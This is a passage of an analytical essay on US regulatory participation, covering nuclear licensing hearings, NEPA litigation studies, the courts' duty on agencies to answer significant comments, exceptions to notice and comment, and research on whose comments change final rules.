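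James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa put more of the blame on opponents in *Nuclear regulation* (1981). The NRC's history of its hearing rules quotes their view that intervenors "have forced delays" and raised utilities' costs, and that cases with intervenors took longer on average. Cohen, who used case records that Quirk had helped to compile, also found that some contested cases took longer, but doubted that the opponents' presence was the reason. Quirk and Terasawa also thought the regulator had balanced the interests of utilities, intervenors and the public with some success.

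They reported that a reactor entering licensing in 1965 took five years and nine months to reach commercial operation, while one entering in 1970 would probably take more than twelve years. But the wait for a construction permit had grown by only about two years, so most of the increase came later, when builders also had to deal with supply shortages, financing problems and design changes.

Hearings on operating licences normally ran alongside construction. In 1981 the Commission warned that some might, for the first time, finish after the plant was built, at a cost that could reach billions of dollars. The Commission had contributed to this risk by stopping licensing after the Three Mile Island accident while it re-examined safety, and then keeping many of its staff on that work.

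### A corroded shell at Oyster Creek

Cohen's scoring method can miss changes that a company makes before a board rules. A modern example is Oyster Creek in New Jersey, which was the country's oldest operating commercial nuclear plant when its owner applied in July 2005 to run it for another 20 years. *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes the case in detail.

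A steel shell about 100 feet tall encloses the reactor vessel and is designed to withstand the pressure if a cooling pipe breaks. In the late 1980s, workers found that leaking water had corroded part of the shell. The owner cleaned and coated it, took ultrasonic measurements of the damage and concluded that the corrosion had stopped. In its renewal application, the owner promised visual inspections of the coating but no further ultrasonic measurements in the area that had corroded.

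Five groups, one of them called Grandmothers, Mothers and More for Energy Safety, petitioned to intervene on November 14, 2005. Their only contention was that the owner should keep measuring the shell. Less than four weeks later, the owner promised one round of measurements in the corroded area. The following April it promised to repeat them throughout the renewal period, and in June it added more.

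The board then dismissed the contention as moot but let the groups file a new one challenging the details of the measuring plan. It divided the new contention into seven parts and admitted only the claim that the measurements would be too infrequent. After a hearing, it rejected that claim in December 2007. A later inspection found a rust stain and a blistered patch of coating, but the NRC considered them minor and refused to reopen the case. The NRC renewed the licence in 2009, and the court upheld the decision in 2011.

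The groups lost completely in formal terms, but the reactor got regular measurements that the original application had not included. The timing suggests that the petition helped, although NRC staff were reviewing the same application and may have asked for the measurements themselves. The dispute did not leave a finished plant idle either, because the original licence ran until April 2009.

### One in 450, or more than one in four

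Researchers disagree about whether NEPA lawsuits are common. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that opponents challenge one in 450 NEPA decisions. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found lawsuits against 28 percent of the projects they examined. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of NEPA decisions and the second is a share of large energy and transport projects.

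An agency can comply with NEPA in three ways. For routine actions, it can use a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action it has already decided do no significant harm. If no exclusion applies, it can write an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the harm would be significant. It must prepare a full environmental impact statement only if the harm would be significant. Ruple and Race used a government estimate that exclusions make up 95 percent of reviews, assessments nearly 5 percent and impact statements less than 1 percent.

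Researchers counted 1,499 lawsuits from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year, which is about 0.2 percent of the roughly 51,000 decisions made each year. Almost all of those decisions were exclusions. Without them, about 2,800 decisions a year remain, and the share that opponents challenged rises to as much as 4 percent. Courts ruled on the adequacy of 16 percent of final impact statements, not counting lawsuits that ended in a settlement.

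Bennon and Wilson took 355 energy and transport projects that had completed an EIS between 2010 and mid-2018 and searched legal databases for cases against each one, including cases that ended without a ruling. They found lawsuits against 100 of the projects, and 89 of those projects faced a claim under NEPA. Opponents filed suit against 64 percent of the solar projects, 50 percent of the pipelines, 38 percent of the wind projects and 26 percent of the new highways.

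The solar figure covers only projects that needed a full EIS, so it does not mean that opponents sue over most solar farms. A solar farm needs a NEPA review only if it uses federal land or money or requires some other federal approval. Figures for a single industry also vary a good deal between studies. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research group Resources for the Future, found challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed an EIS.

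Ruple and Race's figure is useful for judging how much litigation the government faces overall. Bennon and Wilson's figure is more relevant to the complaint that outsiders block too much, because that complaint is about pipelines and power lines rather than routine paperwork. A company planning a large project has good reason to expect a lawsuit, though it may well win.

### What a high win rate can prove

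The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants to limit long legal fights over permits, concluded that NEPA lawsuits mostly cause delay. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal.

Eric Biber, a specialist in environmental and public lands law, criticised this sample in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. Most NEPA cases start in a district court and many may end there, so a study of appeals alone undercounts lawsuits and exaggerates how long they last. The Breakthrough Institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover* (2025), added district court cases, bringing the total to more than 1,400. In this larger sample, the median project spent one year and seven months in court.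 That figure is lower than the earlier 4.2 years partly because it counts from the lawsuit rather than the environmental study, and because it is a median rather than an average.

| Study | What it counted | How often opponents sued | How agencies did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 lawsuits, 2001–2013 | 1 in 450 decisions | Won 63%, lost 19%, the rest neutral | No original estimate |
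| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large projects with an EIS | 28% of projects | No estimate | No estimate of time in court |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 | 387 appeals | No estimate | Won about 80% | Average of 4.2 years from study to end of appeal |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2025 | More than 1,400 district and appeals cases | No estimate | Had to fix a flaw after 26% of rulings | Median of 1 year 7 months in court |

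Even the number of appeals depends on how they are counted. Breakthrough counted about 39 cases a year from 2013 to 2022. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP), which counts only substantive decisions, counted an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2021. In 2025, the year of the *Seven County* ruling, NAEP counted 32 decisions, of which agencies won 22 and clearly lost three.

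Breakthrough treats the agencies' high win rate as a sign that most of the lawsuits were a waste of time. Ruple and Race think nearly the opposite, that environmental groups choose their cases carefully. They cite figures from the law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, who found that environmental groups won 35 percent of their NEPA cases in district court, while other challengers won 16 percent.

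Biber's answer to the first argument also weakens the second. Both sides decide which cases to fight and which to settle. An agency that knows its study is poor may settle or redo the work, so the courts rule on the studies it expects to defend successfully. The government could then win most rulings even if many of the original complaints were sound.

### Time in court and time lost

To stop a project, opponents who sue usually also need an injunction, a court order to halt the work. Injunctions are fairly uncommon. Ruple and Race counted 128 temporary orders over 13 years, about one for every 12 lawsuits, and 118 permanent injunctions. But even without an injunction, a company may hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars while a judge could still cancel its permit. The delay can therefore range from nothing to the full length of the case.

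Breakthrough's main example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. The agency approved it in 2012, and an environmental group sued in 2013. The agency won the case in 2019, but the next year a huge fire burned the whole site before the work had properly begun.

This example counts against these lawsuits, but not entirely. In February 2017 a judge found that the Forest Service had not looked hard enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl, a threatened species, so the group's complaint had merit. The injunction that followed lasted about 13 months of the eight years between approval and the fire. Breakthrough also accepts that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

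The threat of a lawsuit can also cause delay, because agencies lengthen their studies to make them easier to defend in court. Bennon and Wilson found that new highways spent an average of 9.6 years in environmental review and solar projects 2.4 years, although opponents sued over solar projects far more often. They suggest that private developers, who have their own money at stake, prefer to finish the study and risk losing in court, while public agencies keep revising.

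Ruple and Race saw a similar pattern among federal agencies. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years to complete an EIS and faced about a third as many lawsuits as expected from its share of statements. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years and faced 40 percent more than expected. Ruple and Race warned that strict deadlines for studies might lead to more lawsuits. The warning is reasonable, but the pattern was not statistically significant, and highway and forest projects differ in many other ways.

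### Changes that no judge ordered

Breakthrough concluded from the agencies' win rate that lawsuits seldom change environmental reviews. This inference has the same weakness as Cohen's scoring, because a ruling doesn't show what concessions a project's backers made earlier. Bennon and Wilson give examples of very large concessions. To avoid lawsuits over Boston's "Big Dig" highway project, planners signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset its effects, and those agreements accounted for half of the project's cost.

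A court halted the Century Freeway in Los Angeles in 1972. In a 1979 settlement, the state agreed to build new housing at an expected cost of $300 million, for a project originally budgeted at $500 million. The road opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion. Opponents won far more than the reactor intervenors in Cohen's sample usually did, but at great expense to taxpayers and with a long delay for drivers.

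The prospect of a lawsuit can also affect which projects get a full study. Bennon and Wilson cite a 2010 survey in which Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation, public controversy and political attention above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an EIS. Opponents' influence over these officials may have drawn attention to the projects with the most determined enemies rather than those that would do the most damage.

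In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), Biber made the same point about projects that never reach court, some of which may be better or worse because their backers feared a lawsuit. He proposed following every project of an important type, such as transmission lines, from proposal through approval and any lawsuit. That would give a much better estimate of how often opponents sue, though it would still miss projects that nobody proposed because a lawsuit seemed too likely.

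## Whether the agency must answer its critics

A comment on a proposed rule can affect a whole industry, whereas a lawsuit over a highway can change only that project. The commenter also needs no lawyer or proof of standing. But the value of commenting depends on whether officials must address the comments they receive.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not explicitly require an agency to reply to comments. Under section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the agency only has to consider them and attach its "concise general statement" to the rule. In 1946, a few paragraphs might have been enough. But another section of the Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges came to think they could not apply that test unless the agency had explained how it dealt with serious objections.

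### How judges built the duty

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged limits on dust from new plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on tests at existing plants but released the details only after the comment period closed. The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the EPA. It held that an agency could not base a rule on crucial data that only it had seen, and it faulted the EPA for not answering the manufacturers' technical criticisms.

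In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency could not leave vital questions unanswered when commenters had raised them with good reason. The Food and Drug Administration had required processors to heat smoked fish to high temperatures to prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. Commenters objected that this would make smoked whitefish unsaleable and that different species needed different treatment. The agency never responded to the point about whitefish. All eight known botulism cases from hot-smoked whitefish had involved vacuum-packed fish, and the court refused to enforce the rule against whitefish packed in other ways.

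The Supreme Court then limited the procedures judges could demand of agencies. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), Rehnquist argued that if courts kept asking whether an agency had chosen the best procedures, nobody could predict their rulings, and agencies that feared reversal would hold a full trial over every rule. He also rejected the assumption that more procedure automatically produces a better record. But the Court left judges free to examine an agency's reasons, and it sent the nuclear waste rule back to the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the record supported it. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down again, and in 1983 the Supreme Court reversed that decision too.

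*Vermont Yankee* also cast doubt on the *Portland Cement* disclosure duty, since section 553 does not mention data. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, made this argument in 2008, but courts still enforce the duty.

The Supreme Court gave hard-look review its standard form in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials reasoned that carmakers would mostly install automatic belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurers sued, and the Court held that officials should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency normally fails the test, which Lienke (2025), in *Every Court Everywhere All at Once*, quotes in full, if it:

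- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

An agency must respond only to "significant" comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. A significant comment gives a reason or evidence that, if correct, could change the rule. Rehnquist quoted the *Portland Cement* standard that a commenter who alleges a mistake "must show why the mistake was of possible significance in the results". For example, an agency that proposes a limit on chemical discharges into rivers can ignore a letter that merely calls the limit too weak, but it should answer one pointing out that its model used spring river flows and that the lower flows of August would double the concentration downstream.

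### One sentence among 112,000 comments

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much can depend on whether a comment was significant. Smog-forming pollution crosses state borders, and the Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent its sources from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet national air standards. The EPA rejected many states' plans for doing this and in 2023 imposed its own Good Neighbor Plan on 23 states.

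The plan required the pollution controls that the EPA considered cost-effective. For each type of source, the agency worked out how many tons of pollution each level of spending would prevent, and looked for the point beyond which further spending would prevent much less. Suppose, for example, that controls costing up to $2,000 a ton would remove 100,000 tons across the 23 states. Raising the ceiling to $5,000 would remove another 60,000, and raising it to $10,000 only 3,000 more. The agency would set the ceiling at $5,000.

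By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, courts had temporarily blocked the EPA's rejection of 12 states' plans, so the Good Neighbor Plan applied to only 11. In the example, if nearly all of the extra 60,000 tons came from factories in the 12 missing states, the $5,000 ceiling would achieve little in the other 11, and $2,000 might make more sense there. Ohio argued that the EPA should have considered this possibility from the start. Its lawyer admitted that the right ceiling might be the same, or even higher.

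The Clean Air Act lets challengers raise in court only objections that someone made with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. Among the more than 112,000 comments the EPA received, the closest match to the challengers' objection was a sentence in a 40-page letter from the Air Stewardship Coalition. The coalition warned that if the EPA changed its mind about the states' own plans, the agency would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution".

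The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had asked it to, while their lawsuits continued. Justice Gorsuch thought the letter had put the EPA on notice. The agency had said the plan could continue in the remaining states if some dropped out, but he wrote that it had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. She argued that no commenter had made this objection and that it took shape only during the lawsuit. She also thought the rule's documents contained an answer. The EPA had used national data for each industry, so its cost calculations did not depend on which states took part. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, she also stressed that the majority had not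 found the plan itself unreasonable, and that its order could leave many states free to pollute their neighbours for years.

Lienke sides with Barrett about the comment and draws a persuasive comparison with a 2015 case, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to consider an argument that appeared in only two vague passages of a 40-page letter. The EPA gave a clear answer in March 2024, explaining that it had calculated each state's obligations separately, but by then the rule was a year old. A paragraph saying this in the original document might have saved the plan, which the agency expected to prevent up to 1,300 early deaths in 2026.

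The ruling could make rules harder to write. A rule with ten provisions has 1,024 combinations of surviving parts, and Lienke worries that opponents will demand an analysis of each. He thinks an agency should be able to explain why it is putting off that analysis until a court strikes down part of the rule. In a first reaction to the ruling, a writer on Legal Planet expected few wider effects.

### Who gains from having to be answered

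This duty may be the most useful part of the system for a critic with expertise and little money. A retired toxicologist can read a proposed rule, find an error in the dose calculation and submit a comment. If the error matters, the agency has to fix it or explain why it is not an error. Anyone who later sues can usually rely on the same comment, so an expert who cannot afford a lawsuit can supply the argument for a state or national group that can. Ohio, for example, won with a sentence from someone else's comment letter.

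The agency may still answer the expert and change nothing. In June 2026, a federal judge in *City of Columbus* cancelled most of the disputed changes in new health insurance rules but kept a new formula that the government conceded would raise premiums. According to Word & Brown's *Judge Vacates Most Of Controversial 2025 ACA Enrollment, Eligibility Rule*, he felt bound to keep it because the government had explained its choice.

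Companies benefit at least as much. Cement makers won in 1973, a fish processor in 1977, and states allied with industry in 2024. In February 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, cancelled a rule on how airlines disclose extra fees. In that case, *Spirit Airlines v. TRAN*, the Transportation Department admitted that it had not let the public comment on a study that was "critical" to the rule. *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, a note on the Ohio case by the law firm Sidley, concludes that challenging an agency's factual assumptions during the comment period is worthwhile.

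A company usually has better data about its own factories than anyone else, and can pay people to examine every assumption in a rule. But the duty to answer critics can also protect regulation, as it did when the Reagan administration tried to drop the airbag rule.

### Did the courts make rulemaking too slow?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought the courts had made agencies too cautious. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), he used Elliott's word "ossification" for a process that had become slow and rigid. An agency cannot know which of several thousand comments a judge will consider important, so it answers nearly all of them at length and commissions extra studies. It also becomes reluctant to start new rules or revise old ones. McGarity also blamed Presidents and Congress, who had added their own reviews and required analyses.

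The car safety agency that lost *State Farm* was a common example. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after defeats in court the agency largely gave up ambitious rules and turned to recalling defective cars.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim statistically in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the start of hard-look review. If McGarity was right, the department should have issued fewer rules after the 1970s and taken longer over them. The Yackees found only weak and mixed evidence of this, and the department went on issuing many rules fairly quickly. Their earlier study of rules from many agencies also found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from acting on time.

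Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the Interior Department was a poor test because most of its rules were minor and uncontroversial. He expected ossification in the few expensive rules that industries fight. His objection is fair, and a count of finished rules also omits the ones officials were afraid to start. The Yackees' evidence still weighs against the broad claim that courts paralysed rulemaking.

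Agencies have good reason to write defensively when a rule is important. Lienke cites a study of all major rules since 1996, mostly those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. Opponents challenged just over a fifth of these rules in court and won almost half of the challenges, which means they successfully challenged roughly one major rule in ten.

### Rules without comments

Agencies can avoid much of this work by using the exceptions in section 553. One exception covers guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance does not legally bind anyone, but a company that needs the agency's approval may follow it anyway. An agency can also withdraw guidance without taking comments, though Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a specialist blog, notes that the agency must still give a reasoned explanation.

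Rules of agency procedure are also exempt, and the NRC relied on this when it cut back its hearings without inviting comments. The exception has limits. In a 2026 immigration case, the Justice Department had called its changes to immigration appeals procedural, but a federal judge found that some of them would make many people lose their appeals as a matter of course. The judge cancelled those changes, and the government appealed.

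An agency may also skip comments for "good cause", if taking them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A 1947 government manual gave the example of an air safety rule that officials must issue immediately after investigating a crash. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that courts read the exception narrowly and accept "unnecessary" only if the agency has no choice or the public has little interest in the rule.

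Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards. They may instead issue a direct final rule, which takes effect later unless somebody objects. Commenters are in a weaker position once an interim rule is in force. Congress's auditors found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies never responded to comments on about a third of the major rules they issued this way.

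Agencies have long skipped public comment. In the same period, they published 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without first proposing them. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that put the share at about 31 percent for the first half-year of that administration. The methods may differ, but these figures do not show that agencies now skip comments more often. Hart-Curran and Kranz make a better case that the administration has stretched the exceptions to cover rules with large effects.

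### Repeal without asking

On April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* lists ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to apply, including *Ohio v. EPA*, which the government lost for failing to answer a comment. The document argues that comments are unnecessary if a ruling requires the repeal, and that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest.

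The argument works if a court has already struck down the rule. It is much weaker if officials have only inferred from a case about something else that their rule is illegal. Commenters might show that the officials misread the case, or that a small amendment would solve the problem. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit required an agency to take comments even before repealing a rule it had adopted improperly. But in 2026 the same court excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully, because the court agreed that the law left the agency no choice.

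Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the memorandum's theory by August 2026, so courts had hardly tested it. Most of the rulings concern other ways of avoiding comments:

| Rule | Reason for skipping comments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a limit on showerheads, April 2025 | A presidential order | Nobody sued |
| Later deadlines for methane controls, July 2025 | Good cause | The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as moot |
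| Later deadlines for steel plants, July 2025 | Good cause | The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as moot in July 2026 |
| Commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument, April 2026 | A presidential proclamation left no choice | Opponents sued in May 2026 |
| Biden-era standards for cooking appliances | A direct final rule | The Fifth Circuit ruled for the states that sued, August 2026 |

Courts have also disagreed about a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. One court upheld the fee, but in June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down, partly because the government had not taken public comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

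In December 2025, another federal judge in Massachusetts rejected the presidential-order argument in a related dispute. The judge cancelled a freeze on wind energy approvals, holding that agencies could not justify it simply by pointing to the President's instructions.

A more practical weakness in the duty is that an agency can act before it hears its critics. In the methane and steel cases, the EPA delayed pollution deadlines immediately, took comments afterwards and issued final rules in December 2025. The D.C. Circuit held in the steel case that even if the EPA had lacked good cause to act before taking comments, the court "could provide no meaningful relief" once the agency had taken them and replaced the interim rule. The companies had already been spared the original deadlines for about five months.

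## Whose comments change final rules

An agency that has to answer a comment may still reject it. To find out whose requests succeed, researchers compare proposed rules with final ones and look for changes that commenters had requested. Most of these studies find that businesses do better than public-interest groups, but the method can miss influence or suggest it where there was none.

### A change that follows a comment

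Suppose the EPA proposes that factories test their smokestacks every month. A trade association asks for a test every three months instead, and the final rule adopts that schedule. A researcher would count this as a success for the association. But the agency's own engineers may have decided that monthly tests were unnecessary, or the White House budget office, which reviews important rules, may have insisted on the change. The agency may even have proposed monthly tests so it had something to give up.

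Now suppose the association had persuaded the EPA a year before the proposal, so the draft already called for tests every three months. The docket, the public file on the rule, might show no sign of the association's influence. If an environmental group then asked for monthly tests and lost, the researcher would record a failure for environmentalists and no success for industry.

Dockets often omit these early conversations because agencies generally have to log outside contacts only after they publish a proposal. Susan Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that interest groups use this period to shape proposals and to keep subjects off the agenda. If they block a rule entirely, there are no proposed and final versions to compare.

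### More influence for business

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) reports that an early study of eight federal rules, by Marissa Golden in 1998, found that comments had little effect, whoever wrote them. Golden found that agencies generally resisted major changes. When they did change something, they tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used a larger sample of almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. Most of the rules were obscure, and public-interest groups wrote only 6 percent of the comments.

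Lobbying continues when the White House reviews a rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules at this stage and found that changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public-interest groups did. Congress may provide a partial check. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) found that interest groups had less influence over rules that Congress was watching, but that attention from the President made no such difference.

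These comparisons don't show whether businesses win because they are businesses or because they can afford good lawyers. Daniel Carpenter (2022) and other political scientists therefore measured wealth directly. They collected more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and identified over 6,000 organisations among the commenters. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, more likely to have their concerns addressed.

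A group without much money can sometimes supply its own expertise. Occupy the SEC, a group of volunteers with experience in finance, grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. It sent regulators a 325-page letter on limiting banks' speculative trading, and the regulators discussed the letter repeatedly in their final rule.

### Industry's head start at the EPA

Wagner and colleagues could study the period before a proposal because the EPA had voluntarily kept records of many early contacts. They examined 90 rules, issued from 1994 to 2009, that limited toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building. Law students counted the contacts listed in each docket. The students also read the EPA's own account of the significant comments and judged whether each resulting change weakened or strengthened the rule.

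| Average per rule, unless stated | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13. About 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

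The figures on changes are less reliable than the counts of contacts. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change, especially one that favoured public-interest groups, and they could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. The study also assumed that industry was behind every weakening change. Its evidence was that rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, but so did rules with more public-interest comments, and environmental groups were presumably not asking for weaker rules. A controversial rule probably attracts more comments from everyone and undergoes more changes of every kind.

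Even the contact counts do not show what industry gained, because nobody knows what the EPA would have proposed without those conversations. The agency had good reason to talk to the companies, since the law required it to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants and the companies had the data. Still, the counts are consistent with Elliott's complaint that the real activity takes place outside the comment period.

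Environmental groups had been active even earlier, but mainly over the timing of rules. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues think resulted from the groups' lawsuits. These suits forced the agency to regulate pollution it had largely ignored. They may also have made it more dependent on industry for data, because staff had less time to find it elsewhere.

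Negotiation could also continue after the final rule. The EPA later revised about 70 percent of the rules, mostly without taking comments. Cary Coglianese, who studied EPA litigation in the 1990s, described a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 people and groups. Only three groups went on to take part in the court case. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund were not among them, and the litigation undercut positions they had won during the rulemaking.

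### Matching comments to single sentences

Researchers now use language models to compare far more comments with far smaller pieces of a rule, which has made it easier to tell whether an agency changed what the rule requires or only acknowledged a comment. Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Counting citations would therefore greatly exaggerate commenters' influence.

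Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and matched these with about 70,000 comments from 36 rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. The difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, so it is only weak evidence that comments lead to revisions. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

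That last result supports the warning in the smokestack example. If an agency changes half of its draft anyway, coincidence alone will make many commenters look influential. Fan and Yao also found that the EPA was no more likely to revise an obligation after comments opposing it than after comments supporting it, so the agency was evidently not just counting comments on each side.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 agencies over ten years. When agencies modified a provision, 11 percent of the comments matched to it had their wording in the new text, and the agency took up the substance of another 12 percent in its own words. For provisions that agencies added, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. These figures are much more encouraging for commenters than Fan and Yao's, but they cover only provisions that changed, and agencies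 left about half of the proposed provisions as they were. Similar wording also does not prove that the comment was the source, because the agency and the commenter may both have copied a court ruling or a technical standard.

### Arguments, numbers or timing?

Public-interest groups might do worse because their arguments are weaker, too few of them take part, or they arrive too late. The studies give some support to all three explanations, but the evidence is best for low participation and late arrival.

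Agencies accept some kinds of comment more often than others. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Industry lawyers quoted by Wagner and colleagues thought technical points had a better chance than attacks on a rule's legal basis. An agency can often fix a technical flaw without abandoning its policy, and the correction helps the rule survive in court.

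Even groups with good evidence can be at a disadvantage because of what they ask for. Courts require a new round of comments if a final rule departs too far from the proposal. Removing a requirement usually carries little risk of this, but adding a strict new one may require another round. An agency can therefore more easily grant a company's request to delete a testing duty than a group's request to add one.

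Larger coalitions of commenters generally did better in Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, which scored how far each coalition got what it wanted on 76 selected proposed rules, from −2 for a complete defeat to 2 for success on most points. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed by the Niskanen Center about her research, found that agencies were more likely to make changes for coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation.

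Unlike Yackee and Yackee, Judge-Lord found no clear advantage for business coalitions, probably because the sample was weighted towards prominent rules, on which environmental and consumer groups comment heavily. Companies seem to do best when nobody opposes them. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air pollution rules. Public-interest groups filed almost ten comments per rule on those 12 and fewer than two per rule on the rest.

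The strongest predictor of success in Judge-Lord's study was whether a coalition supported the proposal. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, partly because agencies often adopt a proposal with few changes. Golden noticed the same tendency in 1998. A group can therefore improve its chances by influencing the draft, the stage at which Wagner and colleagues found the greatest imbalance. No study has graded the merits of the arguments independently, so weak arguments may still explain part of the gap. But a group that comments on only half the rules and has little contact with the agency before a proposal would do badly even with excellent arguments.

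### Nearly a million letters about wetlands

Advocacy groups often try to make up for a late start by asking supporters to send form letters. Steven Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 of these mass comment campaigns on EPA rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) compares 720 of the campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves:

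| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged them | 81% | 79% |
| Average references in the EPA's response | 3 | 14 |
| Requests consistent with the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The last row covers five features of each rule, such as its deadlines and the businesses it regulated. The campaigns' letters averaged only 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition, so they contained little that the EPA could act on. Most campaigns came from environmental and other advocacy groups, according to Prasad, one of Balla's co-authors, although farming and energy interests ran almost 200.

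Judge-Lord thinks this is the wrong comparison. A group like the Sierra Club sends form letters to put political pressure behind a detailed comment from its own lawyers, so a fair test would compare how the lawyers do with and without the letters. Judge-Lord made that comparison and found little evidence that the letters help.

Two EPA rules illustrate the result. Before the 2015 rule defining which wetlands and streams the Clean Water Act protects, 15 environmental organisations mobilised about 944,000 comments. They got some of the changes they wanted, for a score of 1. In an earlier dispute over fine particles in the air, a coalition of three environmental organisations ran no mass campaign and faced 129 opponents, but also scored 1.

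This evidence may understate the effect of campaigns. Officials who expect a million angry letters may write a milder proposal to avoid them. Public-interest groups also run campaigns they expect to lose, because the letters bring in members and donors for later ones.

The net neutrality rule is the best candidate for one that the volume of comments helped to change. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules that critics thought would let providers sell faster service to favoured websites. It received almost four million comments and adopted much stricter rules in 2015. But President Obama had publicly asked for the stricter version in November 2014, so the comments may have influenced the FCC mainly through him, if at all. Payday lenders, whose coalition mobilised more than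 a million comments, had only moderate success in softening a rule during the Obama years and did not stop it.

The number of comments is more clearly associated with what agencies discuss. In the *Conclusion* to the same work, Judge-Lord reports that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice when they received large numbers of comments. A court can review that discussion, but it does not by itself change what a factory must do.

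### Comments from people who never wrote them

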